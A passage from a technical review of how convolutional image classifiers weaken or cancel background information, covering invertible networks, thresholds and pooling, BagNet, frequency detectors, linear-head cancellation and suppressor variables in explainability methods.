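To undo the step, one computes F(b) again and subtracts it. For example, if a is 3, b is 5 and F(5) is 7, the block produces 5 and 10. From these two numbers, one can compute F(5) and recover a as 10 − 7 = 3. F consists of ordinary convolutions and ReLUs and doesn't need to be reversible. Ordinary networks also lose information when they skip positions to make the grid smaller. An i-RevNet instead moves the values in each 2 by 2 square of positions into four separate channels, which keeps every number.

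Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions of an invertible network on ImageNet. The smaller one had about as many weights as a ResNet-50, and its final maps contained 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the photograph. Its top prediction was wrong for 26.7 percent of the validation pictures, compared with 24.7 percent for the ResNet-50. The larger one had 181 million weights, about seven times as many as the ResNet-50, and matched the ResNet's error rate. When the researchers ran the smaller network backwards from its final maps, the reconstructed photographs differed from the originals by only about three parts in a million.

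The final feature maps therefore still contained the background of every photograph, although the network classified almost as well as an ordinary one. The network lost information only afterwards, when it averaged the maps over positions and then applied a ReLU and the linear head. Because the averaging comes before the last ReLU, positive and negative responses within a channel can cancel in the mean. This can't happen in an ordinary ResNet, because its final responses are never negative.

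An i-RevNet can still weaken parts of the picture. Jacobsen and colleagues calculated how small changes to a photograph affect the final maps. Out of 150,528 independent directions of change, 1,000 accounted for 80 percent of the total squared change in the maps, and 10,000 accounted for 97 percent. Changes in most directions therefore have only a faint effect on the maps, but the network never erases them completely. Jacobsen and colleagues did not check whether these faint directions correspond to the background. Their result proves that a network can classify well without losing information, but it does not show how much an ordinary ResNet loses.

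### What ordinary networks retain

Swapping backgrounds changes how ordinary networks classify images, so their final maps must contain some information about the background. Karjauv tested this more directly by covering the labelled objects. The correct class still had the highest score in at least one background position in 28.7 percent of pictures for the ResNet-50, 24.6 percent for EfficientNet and 34.7 percent for ConvNeXt. A picture counts if just one of up to 49 positions succeeds, but 49 random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the correct one less than 5 percent of the time. With the object visible, EfficientNet's share had been 55.3 percent, so much of the evidence at its background positions seems to have come from the object. Covering the object lowered the ResNet-50's share by only 5.8 points.

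The cover itself can distort these figures. For some classes, the ResNet-50 found the correct class in the background more often after Karjauv covered the object. For jacamars, a kind of tropical bird, the share rose from 33 to 72 percent. Karjauv examined this effect in one photograph of a garden spider on its web. When the spider was visible, the network classified the positions on the web as "spider web", but when a patch covered the spider, it classified some of them as "garden spider". Removing the spider with image-generation software did not cause this switch, but adding the same patch to the edited picture did. The patch therefore caused the switch in this photograph, although nobody knows why it favoured the correct class.

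The spider's web also suggests why an encoder would retain the background. The web is background when the label is "garden spider", but "spider web" is also an ImageNet class. All 1,000 classes share the same encoder, and its input doesn't include the label that determines whether the web is background. An encoder that erased webs would fail on pictures labelled "spider web".

Karjauv's experiment with artificial pictures supports this explanation. Each picture contained three to five geometric symbols, and the label named only one, chosen at random. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures predicted the label correctly about 26 percent of the time, as expected from guessing among the visible symbols. But when Karjauv applied the network's classification head to each position, it correctly identified the symbol at 94 percent of the positions that contained one. The network had kept all the symbols,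 including those the label did not name. Training may therefore weaken only content that is useless for every class, such as plain sky.

None of these studies trained a program to identify the background from the final maps of an ordinary classifier. They show that information about the background survives, but not how much.

### What neural collapse implies

Training can reduce differences in background for another reason. When training continues long after a network classifies all its training pictures correctly, the pooled channels of pictures in the same class become more and more alike. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse. If h is the list of channel means for one picture and μ is the average of these lists over its class, then

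h = μ + e,

where e is the picture's deviation from its class average. As collapse proceeds, e shrinks towards zero compared with the distances between the class averages. These averages also move towards equal distances from one another, and the weights of the linear head line up with them.

In the limit, two training pictures of deer would have the same pooled channels even if one deer stood in a forest and the other in snow. The channels would then contain no information about the difference between the backgrounds, so it could not affect the logits. Real networks approach this limit but don't reach it.

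Collapse concerns only the channel means, and different maps can have the same mean. If a channel's responses add up to 12, the deer may account for all 12, or for 8 with the forest accounting for the other 4. Even an i-RevNet could in principle show complete collapse after pooling while its final maps still preserved the information in every pixel. Jacobsen and colleagues found a milder collapse of this kind in their smaller network. When they compared pictures by their averaged responses, a picture's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class increasingly often in deeper layers, although the network had discarded nothing. About 200 combinations of channels distinguished 100 classes almost as well as all the channels did.

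The class average may include the background. If most training pictures of ducks show water, the average for "duck" can include responses to water. The network would then have to map a training picture of a duck on grass to the same point as the other duck pictures, and it might do so by memorizing that picture.

Collapse on the training pictures also doesn't guarantee collapse on new ones. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the training pictures together, but an unfamiliar background can still push a new picture away from its class average and towards another class. In background-swapping tests, which use pictures the network has not seen in training, the background still affects classification.

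### Does the background stop affecting the logit?

The background seems to affect the output scores less in deeper networks. Seijdel and colleagues tested this with seven ResNets of between 6 and 152 layers. They placed 27 kinds of object, such as pianos and school buses, on white, typical or unusual backgrounds. All the networks did better on typical backgrounds than on unusual ones, but the gap was much smaller for the 152-layer network than for the 6-layer one.

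Seijdel and colleagues added noise to the pictures and found that the networks used the backgrounds. When noise obscured the object, accuracy fell only modestly on typical backgrounds but severely on unusual ones. Adding noise to an unusual background improved accuracy.

Seijdel and colleagues measured each region's influence by moving a grey patch across the picture and recording the logit of the correct class at each step. A region's importance was the drop in the logit divided by its original value, so a drop from 10 to 8 gave an importance of 0.2. On average, background pixels were less important in the deeper networks. Object pixels on white and typical backgrounds were less important too, so part of the decline may come from deeper networks being less sensitive to grey patches in general. The researchers report no such decline for objects on unusual backgrounds, which is better evidence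 that the background in particular loses influence.

Even so, their measurement may understate how much the background matters. They included only pictures for which the correct class was among the network's top five predictions, which leaves out those where the background misled it most. They also averaged importance over the whole background, so if covering one part lowers the logit and covering another raises it equally, the two effects cancel out even though both parts matter.

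Karjauv's results suggest that the responses on the object depend little on the background. Covering everything outside the boxes only slightly reduced the share of object positions where the correct class ranked first, from 33.7 to 33.5 percent in the ResNet-50, from 44.0 to 42.2 percent in EfficientNet and from 58.3 to 57.0 percent in ConvNeXt. This fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that a response depends mostly on pixels near the centre of its receptive field. However, gains at some positions could have offset losses at others, and the boxes themselves contain some background.

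The logit also includes the scores of the background positions, which can outweigh the object's. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers find especially hard, the ResNet-50 classified only 7.2 percent of the pictures correctly, but the correct class had the highest score in at least one position in 38.9 percent of them. In many of these pictures, evidence for the correct class reached the final maps, but the average over all positions favoured another class. ImageNet-A has no boxes, so Karjauv could not determine how much of the competing evidence came from the background.

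### Which claims the results support

The evidence best supports the claim that the layers weaken the background signal, at least relative to the object's. The evidence that the background has less influence on the logit comes mainly from comparing shallow and deep networks. Results for ordinary classifiers contradict the claim that the layers discard all information about the background.

| Evidence | Weaker responses | Information lost | No influence on the logit |
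|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Supported by a few reconstructions | Suggested, if the reconstructions are faithful | Not tested |
| Saleh and colleagues | Supported for the average over channels | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not tested | More lost from the background than from the object | Not tested |
| Seijdel and colleagues | Supported by activation maps | Not tested | Influence smaller in deeper networks |
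| Loke and colleagues | Supported relative to object category | Not tested | Not tested |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | Possible without loss of information | Unnecessary for good accuracy | Not tested |
| Karjauv | Background positions not silent | Contradicted | Little influence on object positions |
| Neural collapse | Not implied | Only in pooled channels of training pictures | Only for training pictures |

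## How can filters, thresholds and pooling reduce background responses?

Convolutional layers can reduce responses to the background without first finding the object. A filter responds more strongly to some patterns than to others, and a threshold sets the weak responses to zero. If the object causes a few strong responses and the background causes many weak ones, most of the remaining responses come from the object. This works badly when the background contains patterns that resemble the object.

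### One signal among many noisy patches

Karp, Winston and colleagues (2021), in *Local Signal Adaptivity*, studied this process in artificial images simple enough for a proof. Each image has k + 1 patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch, at any position, contains the signal, which is a fixed pattern w* of length 1 multiplied by the label y (either +1 or −1). The other k patches contain random noise with standard deviation σ = log k / √k. The classifier has to determine the signal's sign.

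An obvious method is to multiply each number in a patch by the matching number in w*, add the products, and then sum the results over all patches. The signal patch contributes exactly +1 or −1. The noise patches contribute a random total with standard deviation √k · σ = log k. For 1,000 noise patches this is about 6.9, so the noise usually outweighs the signal. When k is large, the sum has the wrong sign at least 49 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Although the filter matches the signal perfectly, the sum fails because it includes every patch, however weak its response.

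To see how much a threshold helps, suppose a channel has 49 positions. The object causes a response of 3 at one of them, and the 48 background positions have independent random responses with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Summing the responses without a threshold gives a signal of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of √48 ≈ 6.9, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 3 / 6.9 ≈ 0.43.

Now subtract 2.5 from every response and apply ReLU. An ordinary layer can do this by setting the constant b in max(w·x + b, 0) to −2.5. The object's response falls to 0.5. A background response Z survives only if it exceeds 2.5, which has a probability of 0.0062. For a threshold c, the mean and the mean square of what survives at one position are

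E[max(Z − c, 0)] = φ(c) − c · Q(c)

E[max(Z − c, 0)²] = (1 + c²) · Q(c) − c · φ(c)

where φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c and Q(c) is the probability that Z exceeds c. For c = 2.5, φ is 0.0175 and Q is 0.0062, which gives a mean of 0.0020 and a mean square of 0.0012. The standard deviation at one position is therefore about 0.035, and the spread of the sum over 48 positions is √48 × 0.035 ≈ 0.24. The ratio of signal to noise rises to 0.5 / 0.24 ≈ 2.1, almost five times its earlier value.

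The threshold removes five sixths of the object's response but more than 96 percent of the noise's spread. In about three images out of four, it removes every background response.

### Average and maximum pooling

Average pooling divides the signal and the noise by the same number, 49, so it does not improve either signal-to-noise ratio. A threshold before it has to remove the noise. Maximum pooling keeps only the largest response, so it discards weaker ones without a separate threshold.

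To compare them, suppose a classifier must decide whether the object is present, and that the object's position has a response of 0 when the object is absent. The table gives the error rates for the same 48 noisy positions. For the plain average, the cut-off is halfway between the expected values with and without the object. In the other two rows, the cut-off is the lowest value possible when the object is present.

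| Method | Objects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no threshold | 41% | 41% |
| Average after a threshold of 2.5 | 0% | 7% |
| Maximum | 0% | 6% |

Maximum pooling does about as well as the threshold here because the object is small and its response is strong. The object produces the largest response in 94 percent of the images that contain it.

A large object with weak responses reverses the result. Suppose it covers 20 positions and causes a response of 1 at each. The plain sum then has a signal of 20 and a noise spread of √29 ≈ 5.4, a ratio of 3.7. A threshold of 2.5 would remove the object, and the maximum would come from the background 99 percent of the time. A channel for a bird's eye may therefore need a high threshold, while one for an elephant's skin may work better with a low threshold and average pooling.

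### When the background resembles the object

Unlike independent random noise, forests and streets contain patterns that can resemble parts of an object. A channel that responds to a deer's antlers may also respond to bare branches. Suppose the antlers cause a response of 3 at one position, and branches cause 3.5 at each of ten others. Without a threshold, the branches contribute a total of 35 and the antlers 3, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Subtracting a threshold of 2.5 from each response leaves 10 from the branches and 0.5 from the antlers, so the ratio worsens to 20 to 1. Maximum pooling returns a branch's response of 3.5 instead of the antlers' 3.

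Raising the threshold does not help, because it would remove the responses to the antlers before those to the branches. The network needs either a filter that distinguishes antlers from branches, perhaps in a later layer whose responses depend on a wider area, or negative weights in the linear head to offset the responses to the branches.

Repeated background patterns cause another difficulty. The noise in the example largely averages out because it varies independently at each position. A brick wall produces nearly the same response at many positions, so these responses tend to pass the threshold together or not at all. The threshold then removes the wall from most pictures but leaves all of it in a few.

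### How training can find the threshold

The numerical example assumes a suitable filter and threshold. Karp and colleagues prove that ordinary training can find both. Their network has one filter w and one constant b, which it applies to every patch Xᵢ:

f(X) = Σᵢ [ReLU(w·Xᵢ + b) − ReLU(−w·Xᵢ + b)]

The network needs two ReLUs because the signal can be positive or negative. When b is −0.5, a response of 1 becomes 0.5, a response of −1 becomes −0.5, and a response of 0.3 becomes 0. When b is zero, the two ReLUs together return the original response, so the network computes the plain sum that fails. Training starts with b at zero and a small random filter.

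According to the theorem, if k is large enough, the trained network almost certainly misclassifies at most 1 percent of new images. The number of training images and steps required grows no faster than a fixed power of k.

The proof tracks how the filter and the constant change during training. At each step, the signal patch moves the filter towards w*. The noise patches move it back in proportion to how closely it already matches w*, so their effect is weak at first and the match improves. The parts of the filter unrelated to w* stay small.

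The signal patch also raises b, because lowering b weakens the response to the signal, while the noise patches lower b, because that removes noise. Early in training, the filter and the noise responses are small, and b may rise slightly. As the filter grows, more noise reaches the output and b starts to fall. The proof's central step shows that as long as the network misclassifies more than 1 percent of images, enough noise passes the threshold to keep lowering b. In a simulation with 1,000 noise patches, accuracy rose as the threshold grew relative to the filter's response to the signal.

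The proof covers a very simple network with one layer of filters, fixed final weights, and patches that each line up exactly with the filter. In a deep network, every layer would have to learn its thresholds while the layers before it were changing.

Using the same filter for every patch can also reduce the number of training images a network needs. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) compares three networks with the same kind of threshold on a similar task, where the signal patch is also noisy. A convolutional network uses one filter for all k patches, a locally connected network has a separate filter for each patch, and a fully connected network doesn't divide the image into patches. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the convolutional network needs at most σ²(k + d) training images. The locally connected network needs at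 least σ²kd, and the fully connected one at least σ²k²d.

For k = 49 patches of d = 100 numbers each, k + d is 149, kd is 4,900 and k²d is 240,100. The formulas omit constants, so these figures show only how quickly the requirements grow. A shared filter learns the pattern from every position at once, while separate filters must relearn it at each position. A fully connected network must also learn which pixels belong together.

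### Why fixed features do worse

Karp and colleagues compared their network with its neural tangent kernel, which approximates the network as a linear function of its weights around their random starting values. Training the kernel can change how much each feature counts, but not the features themselves.

In the kernel, a patch counts in channel j only if |w⁰ⱼ·Xᵢ| + bⱼ ≥ 0, where w⁰ⱼ is the channel's random starting filter and is nearly orthogonal to w*. The proof covers noise with variance 1/d, for which a noise patch has about the same length as the signal pattern. Both therefore produce responses of similar size in a random filter, so a threshold on those responses cannot separate them.

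If the number of channels stays fixed as k grows, then with a probability of at least 99.9 percent over the random initialization, the kernel misclassifies at least 10 percent of images whatever its weights and thresholds. The trained network needs only one channel. The theorem leaves open whether a kernel with many more channels could succeed.

Karp and colleagues tested the comparison on pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They shrank each photograph to 16 by 16 pixels and placed it on a 32 by 32 background, so that the background filled three quarters of the picture. They then increased the background's strength from zero to a maximum. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model kept at maximum strength. The network was a ten-layer WideResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer.

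| Task | Background | Network | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | Photographs of plants | 99.0 | 69.8 |
| Four kinds of vehicle | Three animal pictures | 97.3 | 76.4 |
| Animal or vehicle | Photographs of plants | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Animal or vehicle | Random noise | 96.8 | 85.5 |

Karp and colleagues also varied the kernel's size, in case it had been too small. They placed handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, 28 pixels wide, on noisy backgrounds 42 pixels wide. Without noise, a small convolutional network and its kernel were about equally accurate. With noise, the kernel lost much more accuracy than the network, even when it was 50 to 100 times as wide. An infinitely wide kernel, tested on 20,000 of the digits, was also less accurate than the network.

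These experiments support the claim that learned features handle backgrounds better than fixed ones. They do not show that thresholds are the reason, since signed weights could produce the same accuracy. Karp and colleagues found that the share of active responses in the middle layers fell during training on CIFAR-10, as expected if the network were learning thresholds. But this share, like Yu and colleagues' count of zeros, covers the whole picture, including the object.

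The backgrounds were also easier to ignore than natural ones. Karp and colleagues chose them at random, so they did not help to predict the label, whereas water in a natural image helps to predict "duck". In the vehicle task, none of the classes were animals, so the network could ignore all animals. An ImageNet classifier cannot do that because many of its classes are animals.

### Adding up local evidence

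A network can classify many images correctly without any step that compares the object with its surroundings. Brendel and Bethge showed this with BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 with narrow receptive fields. BagNet scores each small patch separately, so a patch of forest gets the same score for "deer" whether or not a deer is beside it. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet's top five guesses included the correct class for 80.5 percent of ImageNet pictures, about as often as AlexNet's.

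Brendel and Bethge mapped the scores for ten randomly chosen test pictures. Most of the evidence lay along the outlines of objects and on distinctive parts such as eyes and legs, while the forest around a deer contributed almost nothing. The network gave the forest patches low scores because of what they contained, without first identifying them as background.

The method fails where a background patch looks like part of another class. BagNet classified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some green cucumber pieces looked like an apple. It also mistook text on T-shirts for book jackets. Brendel and Bethge point out that because BagNet only adds up evidence, five loose wheels would count more towards "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

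They also applied thresholds to the patch scores. In one test, they set every score above a threshold to one and every score below it to zero, so the network only counted patches with strong evidence for each class. With some thresholds, the share of pictures with the correct class in the top five was within 3 to 4 percent of the original. The exact strength of the evidence therefore matters little once it is strong enough. But these thresholds are applied after the linear head, so a forest patch may score low either because its channels respond weakly or because their contributions cancel.

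Ordinary networks resemble BagNet to different degrees. If a network only adds up local evidence, covering several separate patches at once should change the logit by the sum of the changes from covering each patch alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper networks. VGG-16 also classified 90.1 percent of the original pictures correctly and 79.4 percent after a program scrambled them into textures, so its decisions apparently depend little on the object's overall shape.

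Deeper networks still use many of the same patches. Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13 percent of the image, that counted most for a BagNet with 17-pixel patches. An ordinary ResNet-50's probability for its leading class then fell to 0.26 on average. When they instead chose the squares with four standard methods that analyse the ResNet-50 itself, even the most effective method lowered the probability only to 0.38. Much of the evidence that a ResNet-50 uses is therefore local too, although its layers may combine it in ways that BagNet cannot.

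### Where sharp texture meets blur

A filter covers several neighbouring positions, so it can compare them. Comparing sharp and blurred areas is useful because photographers often focus on the object and leave the background out of focus. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 channels in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that each respond when there is fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. They occur about a third of the way through the network.

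Several tests support this description. When the researchers altered random noise step by step to make a channel respond as strongly as possible, the resulting image had fine detail on one side and little on the other. This remained true when the procedure rewarded images for differing from one another. The training photographs that caused the strongest responses included a hummingbird's head feathers and the mesh of a microphone against blurred backgrounds. Tests with artificial patterns showed that each channel responds most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and that the channels together cover the full circle.

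The weights show how the detectors work. All 15 depend mainly on the same two groups of channels in the layer before, one for fine texture and one for coarse. A detector for detail on the left has positive weights for fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right, and negative weights for the opposite arrangement. In simplified form, with F for fine and C for coarse texture, its response before ReLU is

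F(left) − F(right) − C(left) + C(right).

Sharp feathers on the left and blur on the right give 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Feathers on both sides give 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Blur on the left and feathers on the right give −2, which ReLU turns into zero. A forest that is equally sharp everywhere therefore causes no response, however detailed it is. The middle of a sharp object causes none either, so the detectors mark changes in texture rather than the object itself.

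The next layer uses these responses mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 channels in that layer most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries, including those between objects and background. One channel for vertical boundaries combines the detectors' responses with responses to edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Negative weights can instead lower a channel's response when a boundary interrupts an area that should be continuous.

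Similar detectors exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through each network, so the cue does not depend on InceptionV1's design.

The idea that networks use this cue to separate objects from backgrounds remains a conjecture. The detectors also respond to changes of texture within an object, such as the border between a music player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, and to the text of watermarks. Many of the boundary channels respond the same way whichever side is sharp, so they mark a boundary without indicating which side is the object. The evidence that the network uses the detectors comes from its weights. The article does not report removing the detectors to see whether the boundary channels stop working or whether the background gains influence on the logit.

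### Boundaries and curves within channels

One channel can respond to several different patterns, which makes its weights harder to interpret. A sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, can separate these patterns by describing all the channels' responses at one position as a sum of a few recurring combinations, called features. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's early layers. One of the object-boundary channels that receive input from the high-low frequency detectors split into two features, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur on one side. Unlike the general feature, the fur feature suggests where the animal is. Gorton presents this as an example and did not check how many other boundary channels split the same way.

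Curves are another early cue to the outline of an object. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes channels in InceptionV1 that respond to curves of particular orientations and are active at only 10 percent of positions. Gorton found further features that fill the gaps between these orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) represents curves of all orientations with a single group of directions in the network's responses, so the separate curve channels seem to be parts of one continuous representation. Curve channels are not specific to objects, because a bent branch in the background can activate one as strongly as a deer's back can.

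In later layers, features come closer to representing whole objects. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found features for animals facing left or right, parts of animals and particular dog breeds. In one chain of layers, the left-facing and right-facing animal features contributed to a feature for animal faces, which contributed to features for white fur and dogs' legs.

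Both studies sampled their data in a way that favours objects. Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the strength of their responses, noting that most positions, such as those on backgrounds, respond only weakly. Bozoukov used the ten positions with the strongest responses in each photograph, reasoning that most positions show background. These remarks fit the view that the layers weaken the background, but neither study measured how much weaker the background responses were. Because of the sampling, a feature that responds weakly to sky or forest would rarely have appeared in the training data, so its absence from the results does not show that the network lacks it.

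## How can a linear classifier cancel the background?

A linear head can remove the background by subtracting one channel from another. Thresholds and pooling fail when a channel responds more strongly to bare branches than to antlers. But if a second channel responds only to branches, the head can give the first channel a positive weight and the second a negative one, so that the two contributions from the branches cancel.

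In the smallest case, the object adds s to the mean of channel 1, and the background adds d to the means of both channels:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

With weights of 1 and −1, the logit is x₁ − x₂ = s. The table shows the result for a deer that adds 3 and for branches that add 1 or 9.

| Picture | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer, few branches | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Deer, many branches | 12 | 9 | 3 |
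| No deer, few branches | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No deer, many branches | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Channel 1 alone detects deer poorly, because its response is 9 to many branches without a deer but only 4 to a deer among few branches. Channel 2 alone is useless, since its values are the same with and without a deer. Together, the two channels detect deer perfectly. Setting channel 2 to zero reduces the logit to x₁, so the response to the branches is no longer canceled. Accuracy then falls, although channel 2 alone contains no information about deer.

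Subtraction can also remove repeated patterns, such as a brick wall, if two channels respond to them in a fixed proportion. A threshold may let these patterns through in full. Subtraction cannot remove noise that is independent in each channel, because one channel contains no information about the noise in the other.

### When cancellation is incomplete

The second channel will rarely be an exact copy of the background in the first. Suppose it is x₂ = d + e, where e is independent noise. If the background has variance σ² and the noise τ², a weight of −v on channel 2 leaves an error with variance

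(1 − v)² · σ² + v² · τ².

The variance is smallest when v = σ² / (σ² + τ²). For σ² = 9 and τ² = 1, the best weight is −0.9, and the variance falls from 9 to 0.9. If the noise variance τ² is 81 instead, the best weight is only −0.1, and the variance falls only to 8.1. A channel that measures the background badly therefore gets a small weight and cancels little of it.

The best weights also depend on the backgrounds in the training pictures. An unfamiliar background might add 4 to channel 1 but only 1 to channel 2. With weights of 1 and −1, that background would add 3 to the score, as much as a deer does. A classifier that cancels ordinary backgrounds well could fail when a researcher pastes the object onto an unusual one.

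With more channels, a head can cancel several backgrounds at once. Let h be the list of channel means, a the list of amounts that one unit of the object adds to each channel, and b₁, b₂ and so on the corresponding lists for different backgrounds:

h = s · a + d₁ · b₁ + d₂ · b₂ + …

The weights w keep the object and cancel every background if w·a = 1 for the object's list a and w·bⱼ = 0 for each background's list bⱼ. The dot product w·b multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and two lists are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. Weights that meet these conditions exist unless a is a weighted sum of the background lists. With 2,048 channels, a ResNet-50 could in principle cancel up to 2,047 linearly independent backgrounds.

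Cancelling the background amplifies noise when the object and the background affect the channels in similar ways. If the object's effect a is (1, 0.9) and the background's effect b is (1, 1), the weights have to be 10 and −10 to cancel the background and keep the object's contribution to the logit at 1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each channel then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the logit, which is larger than the object's contribution. Training on such data would favour smaller weights that let some of the background through.

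The background's contributions can cancel at each position or only in the average over positions. At position 3 of the miniature network, the two channels' contributions add up to zero. Two background positions could instead have scores of +2 and −2, which cancel only when averaged. The logit would be the same in both cases, but the class activation map would be blank over the background in the first and patchy in the second.

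### Filters and patterns

The weights that extract a signal can differ greatly from the signal's effect on the channels. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this with the same two-channel example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Their channels are measurements of brain activity. Both contain a disturbance such as the heartbeat, but only the first contains the activity of interest. The second channel's weight of −1 therefore does not mean that the channel contains this activity.

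Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the signal's effect on the channels a pattern. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). They also show how to get from one to the other. If ŝ is the filter's output, the pattern is

a = cov(x, ŝ) / var(ŝ),

where the covariance measures how much each channel varies together with the output. In the example, ŝ equals s. The covariance of s + d with s is the variance of s, because s and d are independent, and the covariance of d with s is zero. Dividing by the variance of s gives (1, 0), the correct pattern.

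*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses a two-channel example to show that the background largely determines the filter's direction. When the object's pattern is (1, 0) and the background's is (1, 1), the filter is (1, −1). If the background instead affects channel 2 twice as strongly as channel 1, the filter becomes (1, −0.5). If the object's pattern changes to (1, 0.5) and the background stays at (1, 1), the filter becomes (2, −2), which is longer but has the same direction.

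A channel that contains only background can even have a positive weight. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, two classes have averages of +1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 and the same average in channel 2. Within each class, the channels tend to vary in opposite directions, so adding them cancels some of the variation. The best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, although channel 2 by itself contains no information about the class. With weights of 1 and 2, the variance within a class falls from 1.02 to 0.42 and the difference between the averages stays at 3.

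Haufe and colleagues then simulated 64 channels on an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a stronger disturbance in the upper left and upper right. All the classifiers learned large, mostly negative weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Over 100 simulated datasets, the correlation between the classifiers' weights and the true pattern averaged between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on how strongly training penalized large weights. Converting the weights into patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99.

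The conversion is less reliable for photographs. The disturbance in the simulation was independent of the signal, but water is more common in pictures of ducks than in other pictures. A channel that responds to water therefore correlates with the logit for "duck", and the formula includes it in the duck's pattern even if the head ignores water. If the head cancels the background only partly, the remainder also appears in the pattern.

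### Filters inside a trained network

Kindermans and colleagues tested whether the weights in VGG-16 also differ from the patterns they detect. For each neuron, they estimated the part of the input that carried the signal and subtracted it. They then measured how well a weighted sum of the remainder could predict the neuron's output, since a good estimate would leave little to predict. The neuron's own weights gave a useful estimate in the first layer, but in higher layers they were hardly better than random directions. Patterns they calculated from ImageNet pictures did much better throughout the network.

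They concluded that the neurons mostly work with inputs that contain a structured disturbance, which the weights have to filter out. Their measurement does not prove that the network learned to do this, because the covariance formula implies that filters and patterns generally differ whenever the input channels are correlated, even with random weights. The disturbance also doesn't have to be background. For a neuron that detects antlers, it could be the colour of the deer's fur.

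Cancellation inside the encoder can cause background suppression. If a filter in a hidden layer has weights of 1 and −1 on two channels, it passes the deer to the next layer without the branches. The arithmetic is the same as for cancellation in the linear head, but it counts here as suppression because it happens before the head.

ReLU makes the task easier in hidden layers, because the weights need to cancel the background accurately only in pictures where the response is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore calculated separate patterns for positive and negative responses. In their second test, they divided pictures into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced each of the most important squares with its average colour. The classifier's confidence fell fastest when they ranked the squares with these separate patterns. Ranking them with a single pattern for all responses worked poorly.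 The linear head has no ReLU after it, so the background can affect its logits in either direction.

### Channels that help without knowing the class

Statisticians call a feature like channel 2 a suppressor variable. It is independent of the class but improves the prediction when combined with other features. Despite its name, a suppressor variable is part of cancellation, not of background suppression in the encoder.

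*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains that a suppressor is independent of the class only while the other feature is unknown. In the deer example, a value of 1 or 9 in channel 2 does not indicate whether a deer is present. But if channel 1 is known to be 12, a value of 9 in channel 2 means that 3 of the 12 must come from the deer.

Many methods for explaining classifiers highlight suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the results of several popular methods on a problem with two features, one a suppressor. When the features' noise was correlated, most of the methods gave the suppressor nonzero importance. The simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* had the same outcome, even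 for methods that do not read the weights directly. One of these was permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the predictions worsen.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that such methods are misleading because users expect the highlighted features to be related to the class. A doctor, for example, could mistake a suppressor for a symptom. But someone who wants to know how a classifier computes its answer needs to know about the suppressor, because the classifier uses it. If a map highlights the forest in a picture of a deer, the map alone doesn't show whether the classifier counts the forest as evidence for "deer" or uses it to correct another channel.

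The same ambiguity affects experiments that remove channels. If accuracy falls when a researcher sets a channel to zero, that channel may respond to the object or only to the background. Looking at where the channel responds can help distinguish these cases, although wide receptive fields make this uncertain. It is also unclear how common suppressors are in practice. The noisy channels in the earlier calculation suggest that many would have small weights.

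### Separating the forest's direction from the deer's

To check whether a real head cancels the forest, a researcher needs to know the direction in which the forest changes the channels. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) presents a method that looks for such directions without labels. For each concept, such as "car" or "sky", it finds a decoding direction, which corresponds to a filter, and an encoding direction, which corresponds to a pattern.

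The method uses both directions to split a logit into contributions from each concept. If concept i has encoding direction sᵢ and class c has weights w_c, then one unit of the concept adds w_c·sᵢ to the logit. A forest can therefore be strongly present in the final maps and still add nothing to the "deer" logit, if its encoding direction is orthogonal to the "deer" weights. It would be a mistake to use the decoding direction in this product, because that direction is for measuring the forest and doesn't describe how the forest changes the channels.

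Estimating a pattern from covariance is harder when several concepts exclude one another. A position that shows a deer usually doesn't show forest, so the responses to the two vary in opposite directions. The covariance formula then subtracts some of the forest pattern from the deer pattern. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by calculating each pattern only from positions where its concept is present.

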